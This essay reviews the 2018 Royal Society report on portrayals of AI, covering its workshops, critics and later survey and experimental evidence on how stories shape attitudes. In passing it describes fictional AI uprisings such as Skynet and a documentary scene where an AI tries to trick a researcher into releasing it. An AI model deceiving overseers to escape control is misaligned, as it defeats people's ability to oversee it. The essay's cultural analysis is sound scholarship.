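# Why AI narratives matter: the 2018 Royal Society report on portrayals and perceptions of AI

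## What the report is and how it was made

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* is a 28-page report on the stories that people in the English-speaking West tell about artificial intelligence (AI), and on how those stories affect public debate, research funding and regulation. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an interdisciplinary research group at the University of Cambridge. The report is dated November 2018 but came out on 11 December. It argues that a handful of films, images and predictions dominate public discussion of AI but bear little resemblance to the real technology, and that people who rely on them may fund, regulate or reject AI for the wrong reasons.

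### Authors and origin

Seven people wrote the report. Four worked at Cambridge: Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director; Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar who led the project on secondment from the Faculty of English; Kanta Dihal, the postdoctoral researcher who coordinated it; and Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College. The other three, Claire Craig, Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor, were science policy staff at the Royal Society. Computer scientists contributed mainly as workshop speakers, though one, Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber, was among the four peer reviewers.

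The idea came out of earlier Royal Society work. In 2016 and 2017 the Society ran the first British public dialogue on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples. A public dialogue is an organised discussion in which members of the public question experts and weigh a technology's uses. The polling company Ipsos MORI also ran a survey for the Society. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, repeats the results. Of the respondents, 89% knew of at least one of eight applications of machine learning, and 76% had heard of computers that recognise speech and answer questions. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it.

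People were encountering AI products without any explanation of how they worked. The project team suspected that people relied on much older stories instead. As the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence put it, AI and robotics "arrive pre-loaded with meaning" because people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them.

The same dialogue gives some reason to doubt that suspicion. Participants who had spent time with scientists judged each application by who was using it, who would benefit and whether the task needed machine learning at all. Those criteria do not obviously come from science fiction. The report therefore makes its claim about narratives and perceptions chiefly for people "not engaged closely with the science or technology".

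### Four workshops

The team held four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, historians, anthropologists, literary scholars, journalists, policymakers and business people.

At the first workshop, on 16 May 2017, participants discussed which stories about intelligent machines recur most often and where they come from. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), one theme was that the most common stories might reflect the interests of some groups more than others. Two weeks later, the team turned to other technologies, and scientists and practitioners who had been through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change described how discussion of each field had affected its progress. In July, at CFI's annual conference, speakers including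 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan discussed how stories influence the way AI is developed, and what the arts and the media contribute. At the last meeting, on 3 May 2018, the team presented the findings to broadcasters, journalists, artists and science communicators and asked what they and researchers might do differently.

The result is expert opinion, filtered through discussion. The report mostly calls itself a "write-up" and states that it "does not represent a systematic review or synthesis" of the literature in any of the fields involved. This affects how much weight the findings can bear, because workshop organisers choose whom to invite, whereas systematic reviewers set a rule for finding studies in advance and report whatever it turns up. Five of the twelve speakers at the first workshop, on identifying the dominant stories, went on to write the report.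 The review process was not very distant either. Amanda Rees, another of the four reviewers, had spoken at the fourth workshop, and Ghahramani had presented work from a different CFI project to the House of Lords committee in November 2017. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they mean that few outsiders checked the conclusions.

Gabriel Recchia of Cambridge presented an analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. But the report lists most of the quantitative work as still to be done: a study of ten years of media coverage, a large survey of whether science fiction affects AI researchers' careers and choices, and a comparison with countries outside the English-speaking West. The report says such studies "would evidence" the prevalence and influence of the stories, which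 amounts to an admission that the evidence was thin in 2018. The project covered English-language Western material, with a particular focus on the United Kingdom, so its findings do not necessarily apply to Japan, India or Brazil.

### What counts as an AI narrative

The report defines an AI narrative very broadly, as any fictional or non-fictional portrayal of a machine to which someone has ascribed intelligence. Examples include Homer's golden servants in the *Iliad*, the Terminator films, a newspaper article about automation, an advertisement for Amazon's Alexa and a scientist's forecast. The report describes intelligence in the words of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, as "the sorts of things that minds can do". An accurate explanation of a spam filter also counts, because the definition doesn't require a narrative to be false. The report criticises the prevalent narratives, the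 ones that recur often enough to dominate public discussion.

The report groups novels with news on the grounds that the two combine into a "narrative ecosystem" that influences the research, reception and regulation of AI. British news outlets, for example, often illustrate articles on AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. When Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote a newspaper article about the promise of AI in 2014, they used a Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, as their starting point. Dihal gave the Lords committee another example, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a set of rules for obedient robots that first appeared in a 1942 short story. She said the laws had formed the basis of regulations used by the US Navy, even though Asimov's plots are usually about the laws going wrong.

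The wide definition creates a problem because the report draws its picture of the dominant stories largely from fiction, while its historical cases of stories having effects are mostly non-fiction. The best known is the 1954 promise by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", which critics of the industry were still quoting decades later. A senior official's broken promise plausibly damaged confidence in nuclear power, but that is weak evidence that a film about a killer robot damages confidence in AI. The inference from one case to the other depends on the idea that both kinds of story belong to a single ecosystem, which the report assumes more than it tests.

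### The argument in four steps

The authors never set their case out as a numbered argument, but it has four steps:

1. **A few kinds of story dominate.** Most prevalent narratives give AI a human-like body and place it in a wonderful or terrible future, and too few kinds of people write them or appear in them.
2. **These stories differ from the technology.** They dwell on a small part of current research, or on machines "decades if not centuries away".
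3. **People and institutions act on them.** Members of the public, policymakers, research funders and AI researchers all take some of their expectations from the stories.
4. **Harm follows.** Debate, trust, research funding and regulation can all suffer.

The argument depends on every step, and each step needs its own kind of evidence. Counting films and articles can show that some stories dominate. The technology changes, so a claim that these stories differ from it could be right in 2018 and wrong a few years later. The claim that stories affect what people do is causal, and causal claims about culture are hard to establish. Harm is even harder to show, because it requires evidence that decisions turned out worse than they would have with better stories.

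The report states without qualification that narratives have "real world effects", but later hedges its claims about harms with "can", "may" and "could".

The report also qualifies its criticism of AI narratives. It says they "can be very helpful", since stories inspire people to enter the field and let the public imagine and argue about different futures. Even frightening stories can be useful. Some participants in the second workshop thought that fear of nuclear accidents had helped to build a concern for safety into the nuclear industry. The report calls attempting to control public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable", and recommends adding to the stock of stories and holding more public dialogues.

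### The press release

The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), gives a somewhat different impression of the report. It opens with a demand for more diverse portrayals of AI in popular culture "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". The next sentence contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the podgy robot cat of Japanese comics. In the report, that contrast appears in a box of suggestions for future research, because the project had not studied Japan.

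The release also uses stronger wording than the report. In the report's summary, exaggerated hopes and fears "may contribute to misinformed debate, with potentially significant consequences", while in the release they can "misdirect debate, with significant consequences". The release calls the write-up a "review" and places all four workshops "earlier this year", although three took place in 2017.

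A critic could fairly read the release as promotion. Its first sentence presents storytelling as a way to build public confidence in the technology, and assumes that this confidence is deserved. The funding adds to the impression. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supported the Royal Society's public lectures on AI, and its ethics unit gave £175,000 to the project's successor, Global AI Narratives, in a grant that began the same month as the release. None of this shows that DeepMind influenced the text.

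The report is hard to read as promotion of AI. It blames developers and science communicators, as well as film-makers, for inflated hopes. It warns that excessive optimism can persuade governments to leave an industry alone while it grows in ways "not aligned with social values". In discussing GM crops, it treats suspicion of corporate control as a serious question about who benefits. Susannah Odell, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, wrote during the project that the public needs independent communicators "who do not stand to benefit personally from the technology".

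Some of the promotional tone remains elsewhere. The report lists slow adoption of useful technology among the harms, and the Royal Society's web page for the project, *AI narratives*, describes public dialogue as "key to continued public confidence" in systems that use AI. After a follow-up event in December 2019, the Royal Society instead described such dialogue as key to "creating trustworthy AI technologies". That is a better aim, since the public can have confidence in a system that does not deserve it.

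### Parliament and the project's claimed influence

The Lords committee had reached similar conclusions in April 2018, before the report came out. Its members wrote that popular culture's version of AI was "light-years away from the often more complex and mundane reality". Many AI researchers had told them that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič instead blamed scientists, who they said exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that an article with "robots" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline gets twice as many clicks. The committee concluded that the government should not intervene in how the media report on AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it.

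The House of Lords report and the Royal Society report share contributors, so the first should not be counted as independent support for the second. Dillon, Dihal and Singler had presented their work to the Lords committee in Cambridge in November 2017, and the committee cited Will Slocombe, a speaker at the first workshop, among its witnesses on the public's negative view of AI. The Royal Society report in turn cites the committee for the claim that prevalent narratives inform what the public expects.

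The committee set aside superintelligent machines, meaning machines that far surpass human cognitive abilities, in favour of "far more mundane" risks that it considered more realistic. The Entrepreneurs Network's blog post *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected to this within days. By January 2026 the Lords were debating a call for an international agreement to prohibit the development of such machines (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

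In *AI narratives*, a short public statement, the University of Cambridge claims that the project had an impact on "policy, society, culture and media". Cambridge gives more detail in its entry in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, which holds the evidence that British universities submitted to a national assessment of their research. According to the entry, the chairman of the Lords committee called the team's contribution "revelatory", the government's advisory AI Council set up a working group on narratives because of it, and DeepMind shaped a discussion of AI ethics around an essay by Cave and Dihal. Boeing paid about £92,000 for a related study of how people imagine pilotless flight.

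Universities write REF entries to win credit, and this REF 2021 entry relies heavily on testimonials from partners. The statement about the AI Council comes from its chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, who had spoken at the fourth workshop. Nearly all of the entry's claims concern the wider project. It cites one article as evidence of the report's own effect on public debate, published in RealKM (2019), a magazine about knowledge management. The Royal Society has since marked the project's page as archived and warns there that the material may be out of date and may no longer match the Society's views.

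## Which stories dominate, and why

The workshop participants described the prevalent AI narratives as sharing three features. The narratives give AI a body, usually a human-like one. They show it causing either paradise or ruin. A narrow range of people write them and appear in them. The team arrived at this description through discussion, so it needs checking against other researchers' counts.

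### Embodiment

Embodiment is the portrayal of AI as having a body, and the Royal Society team gave three explanations for why that body is so often human. First, people in the West mostly regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to imagine other intelligent beings, such as angels, demons and machines, in human shape. Second, they imagine machines doing human jobs. Homer's golden attendants replace servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* works as a translator and diplomat, so both look like metal versions of the people they replace. Third, film and television need actors. Viewers of the television series *Westworld* sympathise easily with its escaping robots because human actors play them.

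Fictional machines with human bodies usually have a sex too, often with exaggerated features. The Terminator has a bodybuilder's muscles, and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), looks like a conventionally beautiful woman.

Films support the general claim. Of 108 different robots and other AIs in 134 popular science-fiction films, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at almost a human level. But the other 34, almost a third of the total, either lacked a human shape or had no single body. Nearly all the films were in English, and about a third were less than five years old when researchers counted them in 2021.

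The report acknowledges such exceptions. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity depends on and worships a single all-embracing system that eventually fails. The AI in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) lives in a mainframe computer and takes on both male and female personalities. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a whole society.

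Films have often portrayed AI without a body, though all three examples come from books, which fits the idea that AI on screen needs one. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity*, science-fiction films of the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on supercomputers, which directors suggested with distorted voices and blinking lights. Cyborgs, which combine machine parts with living tissue, arrived in the 1980s. A preference that changed so quickly can't be due only to permanent facts about human psychology or film-making. Even in the Terminator films, the enemy, Skynet, is a computer network, and the robot in the newspaper pictures is one of its soldiers.

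### Extremes and control

The report's account of extremes comes largely from two of its authors, Cave and Dihal. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
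| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against humanity |

In each pair of hope and fear, the story is about the hope while people control the machine and about the fear once they lose control. Dihal has explained in a lecture that the two are so close because a machine needs human-like qualities to fulfil these hopes, and those same qualities give it the autonomy to refuse.

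The Terminator films show dominance turning into uprising. The American military puts Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. The weapon is the same, but humans no longer command it. *Terminator 2* (1991) reverses the process and makes the frightening robot reassuring. Human rebels capture a T-800, the same model as the killer in the first film, reprogram it and send it back in time to protect a boy, whose orders it obeys.

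The four pairs of hopes and fears are a useful way to sort stories, and a British survey, *Scary Robots*, later used them to question the public. But they don't show how many stories are extreme, because a researcher who looks for great hopes and great fears will find them and may overlook a film in which a robot is mildly useful.

The report gives "a prevalence of narratives of fear" as one of the reasons for the project. The film counts give this claim less support. In the same 134 films, 59 of the machines were servants or assistants, and 49 of them stayed loyal to their owners. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) also found that most mentions of fictional robots in computing research papers were neutral or utopian.

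The *New York Times* has also leaned towards hope in its coverage of AI. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million of its articles published since 1986 for paragraphs about AI or robots. They found over 8,000 and had three people rate each one on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s share of AI coverage, but it started from very little. The raters found only 231 mentions in the whole period, even counting those that only one rater identified. The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction peaked in the early 1990s.

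The Royal Society report cites this study once, when it recommends examining more newspapers, but leaves out the result. That is a serious omission in a report concerned with frightening stories, because the result undermines the idea that the press had mainly been giving the public such stories. It doesn't refute the claim about extremes, though. Fast and Horvitz measured whether articles were optimistic, not how optimistic they were, so a paragraph about slightly better search engines and one about the end of disease could both count. The *New York Times* is also a poor guide to British tabloids, and the count stops in 2016, years before ChatGPT.

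### Narrative injustice

The report uses "narrative injustice" to describe three problems. Some groups are less likely to have written the prevalent stories, they are less likely to be the protagonists, and the stories may repeat stereotypes about them. Singler made the first point more bluntly in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, describing most AI narratives as "written for and by young, white men".

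*Ex Machina* is the report's main example of stereotyping. Nathan, a technology entrepreneur, asks an employee called Caleb to judge whether the robot Ava has human-like intelligence. Caleb is not an expert, and Nathan has picked him because he will find her attractive. The report's description is accurate, but critics disagree about whether the film repeats the stereotype or criticises it. Hermann (2021) reports both views in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. Some critics saw a clever woman who can win only by seducing a man, while others saw an attack on a world that values women by how men respond to them. The report doesn't consider that a film can show a stereotype in order to criticise it.

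The case is stronger when it rests on counts across many films than on an interpretation of one. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney looked at influential films made between 1920 and 2020 and counted 116 AI scientists, of whom nine were women.

The report's one paragraph on race notes that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. Cave and Dihal developed this point into a full argument in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which uses "white" for the colour and "White" for the ethnicity. They examined real humanoid robots, voice assistants and chatbots, stock images, and film and television. White actors played the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and even the bodiless HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* has a White actor's voice.

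People readily assign a race to a plastic robot. Cave and Dihal cite experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a small robot called Nao to match different human skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that its colour suggested, and no more than 20% chose "does not apply".

The simplest explanation for White robots is that White designers and film-makers copy themselves without noticing. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because Hollywood has often made its aliens non-White. Ming the Merciless, the alien villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature. They suggest that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so audiences picture machines with those qualities as White. More speculatively, they suggest that White robot servants allow White people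 to imagine a life of leisure without people of colour, even as servants.

The comparison with aliens is a good argument. The idea about servants is much harder to test, since an all-White film may only reflect who was cast. Some of the evidence is also slight. The section on stock images relies on two Google searches. Cave and Dihal also quote a passage about real robots that describes most human-like models as "Asian or Caucasian", which is a wider category than White.

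Hermann doubts part of the thesis for a related reason. She thinks White casting reveals the exclusion of people of colour from the film business more than any belief about machines, and points out that newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* have diverse casts of robots. Cave and Dihal's reply to another critic, the philosopher Shelley Park, also partly answers Hermann. Park had argued that films present Whiteness in many ways and that more inclusive hiring would not be enough to change it. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) agreed, but maintained that only machines that appear White get a wide range of roles. On that view, the roles that Black and Asian androids play matter as well as their number.

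### Why the range stays narrow

The report mentions a different kind of story, *Conceiving Ada* (1997), a film in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. Few people have seen it, and the Royal Society team gave three kinds of reason why such stories remain obscure.

Some of the reasons are social. Women and people of colour have less access to training, money and influential platforms, which affects how good their work can be and how many people it reaches. Few influential stories are written with these groups in mind, so people in them may also take less interest in the subject.

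Money also affects which stories dominate. Films are expensive, so studios prefer to repeat what has sold before. The report quotes Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, who complained that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". It gives the Terminator series, whose sixth film was then due in 2019, as an example. News organisations face a similar problem because they need advertising income and have little time, so they use a familiar, alarming picture.

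The last constraint is that stories need conflict, and in a perfect world nothing goes wrong. Writers therefore find it much easier to make a dystopia exciting than a utopia.

These reasons don't all explain the same thing. The need for conflict explains why stories about AI feature disasters, but not why the AIs have human bodies, since a computer network can also start a war. Studio caution explains why a successful film has sequels, but not why audiences liked the first one. We would also expect the need for conflict to make fiction gloomier than journalism, because a reporter can write about a promising medical device without any conflict. The optimism that Fast and Horvitz found in the *New York Times* is consistent with this. It is also a reason to be careful about treating films and news as if they had the same faults.

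Some of the constraints are easier to remove than others. According to the report, a single unconventional hit can give studios a new model to copy, and services such as Netflix help low-budget films find an audience. The need for conflict in stories is likely to remain.

### The Terminator and Doraemon

The Royal Society team made three claims about the prominence of *The Terminator*. They wrote that the series "has been shaping the public perception of AI since 1984". They called the Terminator "the image of choice for many print and online news media" in British discussions of AI safety. In the box on future research, they described the T-800 as the figure "most frequently used to portray intelligent machines in the UK". This last claim is much stronger than the one about "many" news media, and the report gives no count for either. The team did not claim that most AI stories resemble *The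 Terminator*, or that most people expect such a story to come true.

Hermann cites some supporting evidence from Germany, a representative 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked people to name the best-known and most influential AIs in science fiction. The leaders on both lists included the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT from *Knight Rider*, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot*. The Terminator is clearly famous, but four of the six are firmly on the heroes' side, and two of them, R2-D2 and KITT, look nothing like humans.

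According to the same box in the report, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but portrays it less as a slave or servant and more as a friend or tool. The examples are Doraemon, a robot cat; Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in 1952; and Tetsujin-28, a giant robot that people operate by remote control.

The contrast between Doraemon and the Terminator is weak evidence of a national difference, because Doraemon is a character for children and the Terminator is not. Much of the contrast would disappear if one compared Doraemon with WALL-E, the lovable rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 American film, or the Terminator with the cyborgs of the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995). CFI's Global AI Narratives project took up the comparison between cultures, and Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how people in different parts of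 the world picture intelligent machines.

Japanese specialists know a much wider range of fictional machines than the contrast suggests. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science-fiction authors to choose 115 AIs. A statistical analysis sorted them into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The selection shows that science fiction as a whole is broader than the handful of machines most people can name, but it can't show which type dominates in Japan, because the experts chose for variety and included foreign works.

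Stories with friendlier robots aren't necessarily fairer. Osawa and colleagues mention the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who criticised the Japanese government's vision of a robotic future for confirming sexist ideas from classic science fiction.

Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the balance between the four reactions in the title varied by country. This alone doesn't show that stories cause the differences, because countries also differ in their economies, their governments and how much AI people have used.

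### Hermann's objection

Isabella Hermann, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, raises the more basic objection that people who study AI narratives often treat science fiction as if it were a forecast, when its purpose is to tell dramatic stories about human beings. She first made this argument in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), a one-page reply to work that included Cave and Dihal's paper on hopes and fears, and developed it in a 2021 article in *AI & Society*.

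Hermann argues that writers start with a drama and invent whatever machine the plot requires. On her view, the usual account, in which they start with the technology and ask what it might do, gets the order backwards. In *Ex Machina*, Ava has a human face and moves naturally because Caleb and the audience must be able to forget that she is a robot. The film doesn't plausibly explain how her brain works, and doesn't need to, so it makes little sense to complain that she is unrealistic.

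The machine is often a metaphor as well. Data's struggle for recognition in *Star Trek* is about what it means to be accepted as an equal. HAL, which insists that any fault must be due to human error, can stand for organisations that won't admit their mistakes. The abandoned robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) is a modern Pinocchio, and the scenes of crowds torturing discarded robots are about human cruelty. All-powerful computers represent the helplessness of individuals before dictatorships and other large systems. Hermann later read Skynet as a metaphor for oppressive systems in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024).

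If Hermann is right, part of the report's criticism does not apply to fiction. Cave and Dihal wrote in 2019 that stories about intelligent machines "should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann accepts this rule for science communication but rejects it for fiction. One of her examples of bad science communication is *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary about whether machines could be conscious. Singler, who co-wrote the report, made it with CFI and another institute. It includes fictional scenes in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. Hermann understands why a thriller needs a human actor in the part, but she doesn't see what a documentary gains from one.

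Her objection makes two independent claims. The first is that films use robots to talk about people, which is a claim about how to interpret art. The second is that the real risks lie in surveillance, discrimination and manipulation by governments and companies, not in machines with aims of their own. This is a claim about technology, so it needs technical evidence, which a better reading of *Blade Runner* can't provide. Teresa Heffernan's argument has the same problem. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), she argues that the AI industry itself has taken fiction literally, and she traces the idea of AI as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, to fictional origins. Even if she is right, the idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

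The best reply to Hermann is that a story can mislead people whatever its author meant by it. A metaphor works only if the audience recognises it, and many viewers may come away with only a picture of what AI is. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) provides a little evidence of this. It describes interviews with 22 people who attended a Go match between a human and a machine. When asked what the term AI brought to mind, most of them talked about films, mentioning Skynet, HAL, the machines of *The Matrix* and the boy from *A.I.*

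Hermann largely accepts this. She warns, much as the report does, that literal readings of science fiction might mislead the public and policymakers. The remaining disagreement is over whether to ask for different stories or for better readers. The evidence from the 22 spectators doesn't settle it, because people can remember a film without believing it. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on non-experts are complex and depend heavily on context.

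## How stories are said to affect trust, research and policy, and what tests show

The Royal Society report's argument depends on stories having effects beyond being remembered. It describes several ways in which hopes and fears taken from the prevalent narratives could cause harm.

### The alleged harms

Stories about an AI paradise lead people to expect things that AI can't yet do, and developers and science communicators add promises of their own. When these expectations aren't met, the public may lose faith in AI and in the people who promoted it. AI researchers had reason to worry about this, because their field had already been through several rounds of hype and disappointment.

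False fears can take up public attention. Humanoid robots make a better story than fragile digital infrastructure, biased decisions and lost privacy, which the team thought were already causing problems in 2018. In their other example, a debate about robots replacing workers entirely can miss the effects of new kinds of business, or of software that takes over only part of a job. Frightened people may also refuse technology that would help them.

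Policymakers may believe a misleading story, or respond to it because voters do. If high hopes persuade them not to regulate the AI industry, it may grow fast and harm people, or grow slowly because it lacks supportive rules. If they fear the wrong things, they may stifle useful work or waste time and money on unnecessary regulation. Research funders may give too much to whichever field is prominent in the stories and too little to others.

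If misleading stories can cause too much regulation or too little, and growth that is too fast or too slow, nearly any later history of AI would fit these claims. Researchers can test them only by taking one causal link at a time, such as whether reading about human extinction makes people care less about biased software.

### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

In 2018 the main evidence for these harms came from three earlier controversies, as scientists and other specialists described them at the second workshop.

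Nuclear power had both kinds of story. Enthusiasts expected a new source of energy to transform society, and when progress was slower than they had promised, public and private investors reconsidered. Others thought of mushroom clouds and invisible radiation, and their fears influenced how governments judged and regulated the risks. Some participants credited this fear with producing a safety culture, and the report draws the general lesson that even extreme fear can make people consider safety early. That makes the rest of its argument harder to apply, because nobody can tell whether a fear is useful or harmful just from how extreme the story is.

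Supporters of GM crops promised rice with added vitamin A and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and worried about genes spreading to other species. According to the report, GM crops became a "lightning rod" for concerns about globalisation, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism, and such concerns can draw debate away from a technology's risks and benefits. This problem differs from a misleading picture of the technology, because someone could understand how a GM plant works and still distrust the company selling it.

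In the climate debate, people who saw a technological problem looked to solutions such as geoengineering, while those who saw an environmental one wanted political, economic and behavioural change. Scientists' terms, such as "low confidence", meant something different to non-scientists. The long timescale also left some of the public feeling powerless or uninterested. This seems to conflict with the report's concern that remote dangers from AI attract too much attention. Both could be true, because a robot war is more exciting than a gradual rise in temperature, but the two cases don't establish a general rule about how people react to distant threats.

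None of the three can establish that stories caused the outcome. The report acknowledges that they reflect "the experiences of individuals", and people who have spent years in a public argument may overestimate how much it mattered. The organisers also chose fields that had been controversial, and did not compare them with technologies that attracted similar hopes and fears but little controversy. Each case also has other possible causes. The nuclear industry had real accidents at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which would have frightened people whatever stories they had heard before.

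### What the British public said

Cave and Dihal published *Scary Robots* with Kate Coughlan of the BBC in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. They surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Of the respondents, 85% said they had heard of AI, and 622 described it as they would to a friend. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, and 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, including six who named the film *A.I.* and two who named *The Terminator*.

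The respondents were worried. The survey gave them eight short statements, based on the four pairs of hopes and fears, and asked how each made them feel. The statement for "uprising" concerned 45% of them and excited 7%. More people thought it likely to come true (30%) than unlikely (16%). Even some of the hopes worried people. AI as "the perfect friend" concerned 30% and excited 11%.

For the "uprising" result, people read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which is less dramatic than the label and doesn't mention a revolt. Someone could worry about that after reading about automated hiring, without having seen a story about killer robots.

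A survey of this kind can't show where the worry came from. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked whether people had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, but not which films they had watched, and they had no comparison group that had grown up without such films. Even if people who watched more science fiction had been more worried, the reason might be that worried people choose frightening films. The researchers recommended further research into the sources of people's ideas. Poorer and less educated respondents were also less likely to know the uprising idea (39% against 47%), which fits poorly with a simple media effect. This surprised the researchers because they believed tabloids promoted the idea heavily.

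The small number of references to fiction doesn't prove that films had no influence, because how often people mention fiction depends on what they are asked. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews about AI and robots with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. When the interviewers asked the students to imagine a terrible future, many immediately mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

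But few of the students expected these futures to happen. Most thought that science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. They found good futures harder to imagine, and the ones they described tended to be vague or to look like the present with better household gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter also found that students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 relied less on films than those interviewed before ChatGPT, because the later students had used AI themselves. They conclude that films affect what people can imagine more than what they predict. The sample was small and young, but this is more plausible than the idea that viewers simply believe films.

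### Frightening pictures and labels

Experiments can show cause more directly, because researchers decide who sees the frightening material. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested something close to the report's complaint about newspapers and the Terminator. They gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also saw pictures of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous robot from a Marvel film. Others saw friendly robots or voice assistants, and some saw no pictures. Separately, participants read a sentence about AI's benefits, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither.

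The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, but they did when combined with text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw voice assistants with the positive sentence. A newspaper that puts a picture of the Terminator beside an alarming article is using the combination that produced the lowest support. Still, the overall effect was small, and the team measured it immediately after a single brief exposure.

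Labels may matter even less. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition, they reported on Good Authority, a politics website. They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen, asking half the sample before the questions about weapons and the other half afterwards. Being reminded of science fiction first had no significant effect overall.

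People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so the first result doesn't show that films changed their minds. The reminder's effect is better evidence because the researchers controlled who received it, but it appeared only among the keenest fans. In a separate article, Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although the label seemed to affect media coverage.

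Neither experiment had people watch or read a story. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) used dystopian fiction in three experiments, though the fiction wasn't specifically about AI. It found that the stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no evidence that the stories reduced political trust, although conventional wisdom would predict that they would. Fiction can therefore change attitudes, but a critic can't tell from the plot which attitudes it will change.

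News may have a more consistent influence than films. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, surveyed a representative American panel and found that following technology news predicted changes in support for AI, while watching science fiction did so only under certain conditions. This is another reason to separate news from fiction, which the Royal Society team grouped into a single ecosystem.

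### Human-like language

According to the report, human-like portrayals of AI also create false expectations, a concern many researchers still share. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like and argued that descriptions of AI affect both how people understand it and which roles they let it take.

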